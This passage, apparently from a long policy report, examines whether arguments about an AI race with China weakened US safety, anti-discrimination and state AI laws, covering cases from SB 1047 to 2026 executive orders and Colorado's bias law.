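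The delays also add up, because each new model is reviewed. A company that releases four models a year, each with a one-month review, would lose 0.4 months a year if *s* = 0.1, but four months, and therefore the whole lead, if *s* = 1. Critics of safeguards are right to ask about the total effect of many small rules, and a government that wants to keep the lead should design reviews to run alongside development.

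The formula leaves out several factors that could change the answer, including theft. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A stolen model would wipe out months of lead in a day, so requiring companies to guard their models properly might do more to protect the lead than to reduce it.

Chinese labs train partly on the answers of American models, which they can't do until those models are released. A review that delays a release therefore also delays the copying, so the lead may shrink by less than the formula predicts.

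Of the factors left out, compounding progress helps the critics most. Suppose China follows the same path as the United States, a fixed time behind. If the amount of research that AI systems can do doubles every six months, a three-month lead makes US systems about 1.4 times as productive as China's, and cutting the lead to two months lowers that only slightly, to about 1.3 times. If the amount doubles every month, losing the same month halves the advantage, from eight times as productive to four.

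That is the best reason to worry about even short reviews, but it applies only during such an explosion, which is also when skipping a review would be most dangerous. If people lost control of AI altogether, it would hardly matter who had been ahead.

The last omission is accidents. A serious one could lead a government to halt development for much longer than any review would have taken, and could also put customers off. At an Axios conference in September 2025, Navrina Singh, who runs the AI governance company Credo AI, said that America couldn't win if businesses and consumers didn't trust its AI. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but banks and hospitals have reason to avoid a product that nobody has checked.

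### Selling chips to the rival

The Trump administration's policy on chips is hard to reconcile with the claim that America can't risk losing a month. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* reports that by September 2025 the administration had moved ahead with plans to let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China, with the government taking 15% of the revenue. "It is mortgaging our future as a country to sell these chips to China," Dario Amodei said. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said he measured success by market share, which makes foreign sales part of winning. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted the world to build on American technology.

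Amodei was thinking of the race to build the best models, while Krishnan was thinking of the contest over diffusion. Lee (2025) is less charitable in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*, and accuses the administration of using China as a bogeyman against state AI laws but dropping that argument when technology companies want to sell there.

Parrack's estimates for leading labs allow a rough illustration of how much sales could affect the lead. If sales doubled the Chinese lab's computing power, the American lab's advantage in computing power would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75 times. If research speed follows the square root of computing power, the American lab's advantage in speed would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.3 times. In the time the American lab took to make a year's progress, the Chinese lab would make about nine months' worth instead of six and a half. It would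 gain more than two and a half months a year, nearly as much as it would from a three-month American review that stopped all work.

The effect on the lead is probably smaller. By the same arithmetic, the American lead should already be growing by more than five months a year, but it isn't, presumably because Chinese labs save so much effort by copying. A smaller sale would also matter less. But chips also let a country run more copies of whatever models it has, an advantage that a safety review of American models wouldn't give it.

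The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that smuggling and weak enforcement of export controls have left China with the computing power it needs, and that a 2025 rule sorting countries into three tiers offended many American allies. Meanwhile, China was offering the world free models. The complaint about allies seems fair, but the claim about computing power is harder to accept given later estimates that the United States has seven to nine times as much as China.

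Abiri is also skeptical. He points out that DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia's H800 chips despite the controls, and that Nvidia lost $8 billion of sales in a single quarter. But Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the controls, so DeepSeek's success is also evidence of what Chinese labs can do when they can buy American chips. Abiri also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign the controls had harmed innovation. He doesn't say whether those companies were Chinese buyers or American sellers, and the finding supports his argument only if they were Chinese.

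### Does China go without rules?

Many versions of the race argument assume that only America would slow down. Sacks thought it obvious that China would not impose anything like Biden's order on its own companies. Manning (2025) wrote in *AI Arms Race 01*, an American Security Project newsletter, that Chinese firms showed "little to no regard" for the safeguards needed to prevent catastrophic failures.

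China has more binding national rules for chatbots than the United States does. Its main regulation on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, including chatbots and search engines. Jernite and colleagues describe most of the duties below, and Abiri mentions the labels.

| Duty | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Filing | Tell the internet regulator about the model's size, design and core logic, and display the filing number |
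| Training data | Document the sources, show that they are legal, and explain how it filters out illegal material |
| Security assessment | Test the model's answers to a standard set of sensitive prompts |
| Content | Keep the answers in line with "core socialist values" |
| Labeling | Mark synthetic media |

These rules can delay releases. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months in 2023 while regulators assessed it. According to Abiri, most leading Chinese models were later cleared within weeks, once the paperwork was standard, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Chinese models were catching up with American ones throughout this period. The rules control what a company offers to the public, so it can keep training while it waits. In the formula, this means a low *s*.

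The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued in 2025 that China's approach is strategically lenient and may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Changes to the 2023 regulation offer some support for this. The government dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and its unrealistic demand that all output be accurate, but kept the political controls. Abiri concludes that Beijing loosens procedures that slow development but keeps its hold on content.

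Zhang's argument is a fair reply to those who cite the length of China's rulebook, since what matters in a race is how strictly officials enforce the rules. It also means that an American rule of similar weight would not be a great handicap. The content of China's rules is a better reason for concern. Testing a model for forbidden political opinions does not stop it from helping someone build a weapon, and it lends some support to Cruz's fear about the values that Chinese models would carry abroad. Manning is therefore wrong if she means that China does not regulate AI, but she is closer to the truth about protection against catastrophes.

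Even in China, at least one company has given up some capability for safety. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Even with this safeguard, Kimi became the best open-weight model in the world on general tests. The safeguard may not have made the model much safer, however. It still scored far above the previous Kimi's 33% on the same hacking test, and because its weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can train the missing material back in.

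## How has the race argument changed American AI safety rules?

Warnings about China may have weakened AI rules that posed little threat to the American lead. They had the most effect on President Trump, who cited an AI race when he ordered officials to fight state AI laws in December 2025. In May 2026, he cited the lead over China when he refused to sign an order on reviewing new models. He later signed a version with a shorter review period. The warnings had less effect elsewhere. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risk.

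### Three questions about influence

Politicians rarely explain what would have changed their minds, so anyone looking for influence has to infer it. Three questions help:

1. Did someone make the race argument before the decision, and did the people deciding either hear it or make it themselves?
2. Did the text change in the direction that the argument urged?
3. Could something else explain the result just as well, such as the cost of compliance, a general dislike of regulation, a view about the proper powers of states, or campaign money?

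An official's public mention of China is weak evidence that the race argument persuaded that official. Suppose, for illustration, that officials whom the argument persuaded mention China 90% of the time, and that officials who acted for other reasons mention it 70% of the time because it sounds good. A mention then multiplies the odds that the argument persuaded the official by 9/7, or about 1.3. Private conversations, changes to a draft, and pairs of similar cases in which the same person decided differently are usually stronger evidence.

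### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

Opponents made the race argument well before Governor Gavin Newsom had to decide, including on the website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for. OpenAI wrote that August that the bill could slow progress and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should write the rules because AI mattered so much for national security and competitiveness. Eight California Democrats in the US House also asked Newsom to veto the bill. The legislature had already softened it by dropping a proposed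 new state agency and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. But those changes largely followed suggestions from Anthropic, which wanted the bill to focus on deterring catastrophes and later judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His veto message does not mention China. He objected that the bill regulated models based only on their size and cost, so it would apply strict standards to harmless uses of large models and miss dangerous small models. He also rejected the claim, similar to OpenAI's argument, that California had no role in regulating AI's risks to national security.

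Newsom did care about California's own leadership in AI. In the message, he pointed out that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and earlier that month he had said he wanted it to keep its dominance. A governor can fear that companies will move to Texas without considering competition with China. The race argument passes the first question, but on the third there are too many other explanations, including heavy lobbying and a real disagreement about how to design the bill.

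### Biden's order and the moratorium

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, which ended the requirement that developers of the largest models report their test results to the government. He had promised in December 2023 to revoke it. The Republican platform of July 2024 justified repeal by saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. That passage did not mention China.

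The race argument was circulating at the time. The *Washington Post* reported that same month that Trump's allies were drafting a plan for military "Manhattan Projects" in AI and a review of burdensome rules. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". But on his first day he also revoked 77 other Biden actions, many unrelated to technology, so he would very probably have revoked the AI order even if China had no AI industry. According to AGORA, Biden's order itself aimed to improve American leadership and competition in AI, so concern about leadership didn't require repealing it.

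The revocation left some federal AI safety work in place. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a center in the Commerce Department still tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, a process that began under Biden.

The House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, by 215 votes to 214. Its supporters had warned about China, but the vote shows very little about whether that argument persuaded members. House leaders had put the moratorium into a huge budget bill that also contained Trump's tax cuts, so Republicans who opposed the moratorium had to vote for it or defeat the whole package. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had.

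The Senate is a better test because it voted on the moratorium separately. Ted Cruz first rewrote it so that states with AI laws would lose some federal broadband money. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and performers' rights. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day or so. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had opposed it, and so had seventeen Republican governors, who objected to Washington taking away their states' powers.

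The count exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. Still, senators who had heard repeatedly that state laws would help China chose to leave those laws alone. That autumn, supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, where a national security argument should have had its best chance, but they failed again.

### Trump's order against state laws

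In November 2025, while Congress was considering the defense bill, Trump wrote on social media that China would easily catch up in AI unless one federal standard replaced the states' laws. An order he signed on December 11 used the same reasoning, describing the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and concluding that companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation".

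The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some broadband money. The order also directed officials to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI rules, except those on child safety, and to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models.

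The answer to the first two questions is more clearly yes here than in any other case. The person who made the decision had made the race argument himself a few weeks earlier, and the order cites it as the reason for acting. There were other motives too. The order criticizes a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination because it could force models to give false answers, which is a complaint about ideology. Startups had also complained about the cost of following fifty sets of rules. A similar order might have been issued without the race argument, but it would have had to open with a different reason.

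The effect on safeguards is harder to see. The order could not cancel a state law, so it had to work through lawsuits, money and fear. State lawmakers moved from broad bills to narrower ones around this time, as Levy reported, but some had already struggled to pass the broad ones.

### California and New York pass laws anyway

In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. The race narrative had become much more prominent since the veto, because DeepSeek had released R1 and Trump had published his Action Plan. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom, again raising competition with China, and asked California to accept a company's federal or European safety commitments in place of separate state requirements. That Newsom still signed SB 53 is some evidence that fear of China did not decide the SB 1047 veto, but the bill had also changed a great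 deal, which could also explain the different outcome.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required, and large developers must publish it |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Complete shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
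| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, more for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

Newsom appears to have cared about what the bill would require. Between the two decisions, he asked a group of academics for advice. Their report recommended transparency and incident reporting, which became the core of SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The race argument may still have had an indirect effect by making Wiener less ambitious, but the veto alone would have done that.

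New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. In November, the super PAC Leading the Future made the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, its first target in the congressional elections, and said laws like RAISE would let China win the race for AI leadership. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, about a week after Trump's order, but only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the highest penalty to $3 million.

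The super PAC wanted changes in this direction, so the answer to the second question is a partial yes. But Hochul's explanation was that she wanted New York to share a standard with California while the federal government did nothing. That reason addresses the complaint about a patchwork, but it doesn't depend on the claim that a safeguard would make America lose the race. The timing also shows that Trump's order did little to deter her.

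### The order Trump refused to sign

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws. Cybersecurity had not been a high priority for the administration until then, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials began drafting an order that would let the government examine such models early, and some publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", Lennett reports. But the draft order gave nobody the power to keep a model off the market, as the Food and Drug Administration can do with a drug.

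Early reports made the draft look stricter than it was. The day before the planned signing, Axios reported that companies would share models at least 90 days before releasing them to the public. The text that Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published a few days later set 90 days as the maximum. The period would also end earlier than Axios suggested, when the developer gave the model to its first "trusted partners". The company and the government would choose these partners together, and the partners would use the model to protect systems such as power grids and banks before its public release.

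Anthropic and OpenAI favored the voluntary reviews, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservative leaders had asked Trump to sign the order and to go further. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some in the industry had wanted a limit of 14 days instead of 90.

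David Sacks, who had left his White House post in late March, probably did the most to stop the signing. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, which summarizes press reports, says officials thought he supported the order until he began raising concerns the night before the ceremony. He then phoned Trump on Thursday morning, May 21, which surprised White House staff. According to Gizmodo's account of Politico's reporting, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating with the government, that a federal review could slow innovation and give China an edge, and that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory. Only the second point is the race argument, and Trump repeated it when he told reporters why he hadn't signed.

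The *Washington Post* reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called Trump and helped persuade him not to sign. Musk wrote that this was false and that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). Neither denial covers Sacks, so even if both are true, there is still a case that he influenced Trump.

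*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Reports that several chief executives couldn't attend offer a third explanation, but a scheduling problem doesn't explain why the review period then shrank. Trump's dislike of regulation is a more serious alternative to the race argument. It would explain why he was easy to persuade, but he also disliked regulation the day before, when he was apparently willing to sign. The best-documented change overnight is that Sacks spoke to him. Nobody outside the conversation can know which of Sacks's points persuaded him.

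### What changed between May and June

Trump signed the order, now Executive Order 14409, privately on June 2, twelve days after the canceled ceremony. The two texts are mostly the same.

| Provision | May draft | June 2 order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Praises American leadership and the refusal to "stifle" innovation with burdensome rules | Same |
| Government systems | Officials must strengthen their defenses, with most deadlines at 30 days | Same |
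| Software flaws | A voluntary clearinghouse to find and fix them | Same |
| Models covered | The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after classified tests of hacking ability | Same |
| Government's early access | Voluntary, for up to 90 days before other trusted partners | Voluntary, for up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's role | Officials consult the head of its standards institute, NIST | Officials consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the head of NIST |
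| Trusted partners | Company and government choose them together | Same |
| Licensing | No authority for a mandatory license or approval | Same |
| Crime | Prosecutors must give priority to AI-assisted hacking | Same |
| Rights in court | None | Same |

Some press accounts overstated the difference between the May draft and the signed order. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) called the signed version narrower in scope, but the order covers the same models and gives the same agencies the same tasks as the draft. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) took the licensing ban and the shorter period as signs that the order was more favorable to industry, but the May draft contained the same ban, word for word. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*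 (2026) more accurately found that the core of the plan had "survived intact".

Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thinks Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". That seems right about the text of the order. The companies that disliked it still got a government definition of a dangerous model, a classified process for applying that definition, and the possibility that "voluntary" terms will become more binding. Davis Wright Tremaine also raises this last possibility. Its concern, which is reasonable but unrelated to China, is that the NSA can set the threshold in secret and officials could use their early access to win concessions.

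The loss of up to 60 days is real, but its importance is hard to judge because under either version a company could offer the government a week or nothing. Companies would have learned from the larger number how much time officials thought they needed, and it would have been awkward to offer far less. Thirty days may be too short to find out what a model can do and to fix the flaws it finds in a bank's software. No public document explains how the White House arrived at 30. It looks like an ordinary compromise between the 14 days industry had asked for and the 90 the draft allowed, though Sacks's warning probably strengthened industry's position.

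After June, the administration continued to avoid binding rules. It circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that would set and enforce rules for companies with state-of-the-art models, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the draft stalled. In September, Trump rejected a slower pace within two days of some industry leaders calling for one, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

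On September 29 Trump and a group of executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies for four layers of safety controls but has no penalties or timeline. Stan (2026) recounts in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft after a conversation at the state dinner for Xi Jinping. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign.

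Trump promised that day never to stifle AI and added, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). A large lead undercuts the race argument for that promise, because the argument depends on a close rival. A president who draws the same conclusion from a small lead and a large one may not be relying on the size of the lead, and this is the best reason to take the ideological explanation seriously.

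### Congress tries a trade

The moratorium offered states nothing in return for their powers. Later federal proposals have offered more and more.

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026) and write some existing federal programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte recommended it as a way to protect Americans and ensure that the country "continues to lead the world in AI" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026).

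Seven weeks later, Obernolte turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require frontier developers to publish descriptions of their models, make plans for managing risk, undergo independent audits, report incidents, and assess catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger companies. Independent audits were among the SB 1047 provisions that California gave up to get SB 53. Obernolte again promised that the bill would keep the United States the global leader in AI.

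Obernolte therefore justifies both of his bills by appealing to leadership, and the second contains safeguards that federal law lacks. He uses competition with other countries to argue for a single national rule, but the rule he proposes is stricter than what most states have. One could say that he adopts the race narrative without accepting the race argument for weaker safeguards. The preemption could still do harm, because models change every few months and states would be unable for three years to respond to a danger that Congress had missed.

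Anthropic had also been circulating a bill confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on October 16. According to The Next Web, the bill would have let the government block a model only if officials convinced a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, required no license for evaluators, and overridden some state laws. Safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Even a company that supports safeguards has wanted limits on state laws, so support for uniform rules isn't just a pretext for deregulation.

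None of these proposals became law before the November elections. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI in September but no quick path to doing so. By the end of that month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all': Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026).

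### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. They flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Associated Press figures in Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. In *Democrats win Congress*, Rijo (2026) thinks the result upends Republican plans to preempt state AI laws.

High prices, the war with Iran and corruption hurt Republicans more than AI did, so voters weren't passing judgment on the race argument. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests over data centers. That fits the July survey, in which few voters called AI a top issue.

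The elections do offer some evidence about campaign money, one of the rival explanations in the third question. Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, according to Hashim, while committees that favor AI safety rules did well. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), summarizing the journalist Casey Newton, says that Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars and that he and the pro-AI super PACs got almost nothing for their money. Candidates may still fear being the next target, but legislators who went along with the race argument because of the money behind it now have less reason to do so.

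Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. That is possible, but Democrats would need Republican votes. Early counts suggested that Democrats might hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Even then, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members to override him. The outcome may therefore depend on Trump, who has been the most receptive to the race argument, although Hashim thinks the election defeat could make him more willing to sign.

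The FRONTIER Act and the other bills now pending will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Until Congress passes a law, state laws remain in force. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections even if a federal standard eventually arrives.

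### The cases compared

The last column rates the evidence that the race argument affected the result, which is a separate matter from how important the result was.

| Case | Outcome | Other likely explanations | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Vetoed | Design of the bill, California's economy, lobbying | Weak |
| Biden's order, January 2025 | Revoked | Campaign promise, party politics | Weak |
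| Moratorium in the House, May 2025 | Passed by one vote | Tax cuts in the same bill | Weak |
| Moratorium in the Senate, July 2025 | Removed, 99 to 1 | | The argument failed |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Became law | | The argument failed |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Signed, but cancels no state law | Companies' costs, ideology | Strong for the order, weak for its effect on states |
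| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Became law with weaker terms | Wish to match California, lobbying | Failed to stop the law; weak for the changes |
| Canceled signing, May 2026 | Twelve-day delay | Trump's dislike of regulation, absent executives | Moderate |
| Review period, June 2026 | Cut from 90 days to 30 | Bargaining with industry | Moderate |
| Obernolte's bills, 2026 | Pending | Wish for one national rule | Too early to tell |

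Where the evidence is moderate or strong, one man made the decision without needing a vote or a public reason that would satisfy opponents. In the Senate and the state capitals, people with other things to protect, such as children, musicians or their own state's powers, could insist on weighing them against the race. Securitization theory, which stresses the importance of the audience, would predict this difference.

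The table can't include safeguards that nobody proposed. A legislator who expects a super PAC to accuse her of helping China may omit a provision from the first draft, leaving no record of it. Wiener's second bill was much milder than his first, and federal officials who once spoke of an FDA for AI wrote an order that ruled out licensing before Sacks called. The race argument may have had more effect at the drafting stage than in any of the decisions above, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it did.

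## What has happened to rights, copyright and environmental protections in America and Europe?

Opponents of safeguards have used the AI race to argue against rules on hiring software, copyright and power plants, subjects far removed from superintelligence or war. Protections against discrimination have lost the most. Colorado replaced its pioneering law before it took effect, and federal agencies dropped much of their work on biased algorithms. Protections for copyright and children's safety have held up better. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI by 12 to 16 months, but it attributed the delay to its own late preparations, and its leaders worry about falling behind America as well as China.

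### Colorado's law on biased decisions

On May 17, 2024, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the first broad American law against algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people unfairly because of traits such as race, sex or disability. The law covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, a place at school or medical care. It would have required developers and the organizations using their products to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

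Polis, a Democrat, signed the law "with reservations" and asked industry to help "fine tune" it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He objected that it judged the results of using AI regardless of intent, and he worried about Colorado's technology companies. The R Street Institute joked in *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* that his letter could have been a veto notice.

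Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session and again in a special session that August, so they postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026. Polis then asked a group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which names only Colorado's. He made the race argument at the signing, saying "there's only going to be one winner" and that Chinese companies have a single place to go for approval, the Denver Gazette (2025) reported. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law on April 9, 2026. Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case, which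 Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes as the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law under the order.

In the announcement by the Justice Department (2026), two officials gave different reasons for challenging Colorado's law. Brett Shumate, who runs the civil division, said that "America's success in the AI race will depend on removing barriers" and that laws like Colorado's threaten national security. Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the civil rights division, objected to "woke DEI ideology". Shumate's race argument was more useful in the press release than in court, because a judge can't strike down a state law on the grounds of competition with China. The legal claim was closer to Dhillon's complaint. The department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional differences between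 groups while exempting software that promotes diversity.

Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, agreed not to enforce the law until he had written detailed rules for it, and the court paused the case. On May 14 Polis signed a replacement law. The comparison below relies mainly on *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed many of the changes.

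| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programs and impact assessments by organizations using AI | Yes | No |
| Reports to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Notice to people whom the software affects | Yes | Yes, but many industries are exempt |
| Right to correct data and ask for human review | Yes | In some cases |
| Start date | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

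The new law does not mention algorithmic discrimination, CFO Dive reports, though older civil rights laws still forbid discrimination by employers and landlords whatever tools they use. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Weiser scheduled a hearing on the new rules for October 26, with enforcement still suspended. The order by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gives xAI 28 days after he adopts the rules to renew its challenge.

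Colorado's law moved much closer to what the Trump administration wanted, and Squire Patton Boggs thinks the administration's pressure was part of the reason. But most of the process came before that pressure. Polis had wanted changes for two years, and both the delay and the negotiating group predate Trump's order. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that worries about overregulation, including an EU agreement of May 2026, led to the group's creation, but the group already existed before that agreement. Polis had also backed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, so the administration didn't need to persuade him. The federal lawsuit probably made legislators more willing to delete the disputed duty than to repair it, since the provisions they removed were largely the ones being challenged.

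The 2024 law seems unlikely to have threatened America's lead in frontier models, because a landlord can check tenant-screening software for bias without interrupting anyone's training run. The law could have slowed adoption a little, and Shumate did mention adoption "across sectors", but slower adoption by Colorado's lenders would be an economic cost that doesn't threaten national survival.

### Does preventing bias make a model lie?

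Trump's order also objects that Colorado's law might force models to produce false results. The objection is partly right. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of every 100 applicants from one group and 42 of every 100 from another, so the second group's rate is 70% of the first's. In hiring, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign of disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it.

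The lender could raise the ratio by adding points to the second group's scores. If the scores had accurately predicted who would repay, this would make them less accurate, which is the case Trump has in mind. But the lender might find that the model relies on postal codes, which lower the second group's scores without improving the predictions. Removing the codes would reduce the gap without falsifying any scores. Colorado required reasonable care, not equal approval rates, and Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that the law never expressly told companies to build in ideological bias.

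Federal policy has moved in the same direction as Colorado's. The Biden administration had told agencies to assess AI that affects people's rights, and to check it for discrimination, before using it. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced those instructions with ones written under Trump's order on "global AI dominance". Agencies must still test high-impact systems and keep people in charge of them, but they no longer have specific duties to find and reduce discrimination. That July, the Action Plan told the government's standards institute to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks.

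The race argument is part of the justification for both documents, but ideology explains the changes better. In the same month as the budget office's new instructions, Trump ordered agencies to stop prioritizing disparate-impact cases of any kind. Competition with China does not explain that order, because it included cases unrelated to AI.

The campaign continued after Colorado gave way. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, proposed a policy on companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. News From The States reports that the proposal mentioned Colorado's original law, though Polis had already signed its replacement.

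### Children's safety becomes a bargaining chip

Trump's order exempted child safety from the federal law that he asked his advisers to draft. But the race argument should apply to child safety too. If checking software for bias slows a company down, so does checking a chatbot for conversations about suicide. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, praises him for positioning America to win "the global race" and then distinguishes protections such as child safety from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Nobody who makes this distinction has shown that complying with such mandates takes more time than complying with child safety rules.

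Politicians probably spare rules that protect children because they are popular and hard to attack in public. Marsha Blackburn had already helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, partly over child safety. By June 2026 the White House was offering Congress a trade, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The White House would accept age checks and the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take care to protect minors. It would also accept the NO FAKES Act, which would give people control over digital copies of their voice and likeness. In return, Congress would block state AI laws. Free speech groups objected. Soon afterward, the House passed a bipartisan package on children's online safety, according to *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (Miller, 2026).

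Whether such a trade would help or hurt parents depends more on the wording of the preemption clause than on competition with China. A federal law would protect children in states that have done nothing, but it could also stop other states from responding to new products.

The exemption in Trump's order limits only what his advisers may propose to Congress. It does not limit which state laws the Justice Department may challenge. In August 2026 the department supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The EU had adopted a similar ban a few weeks earlier.

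### Does China train for free?

Copyright law generally requires permission to copy a protected work. American law makes an exception for fair use, which judges assess by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. AI developers copy millions of books, articles and pictures to train their models, and say this is fair use.

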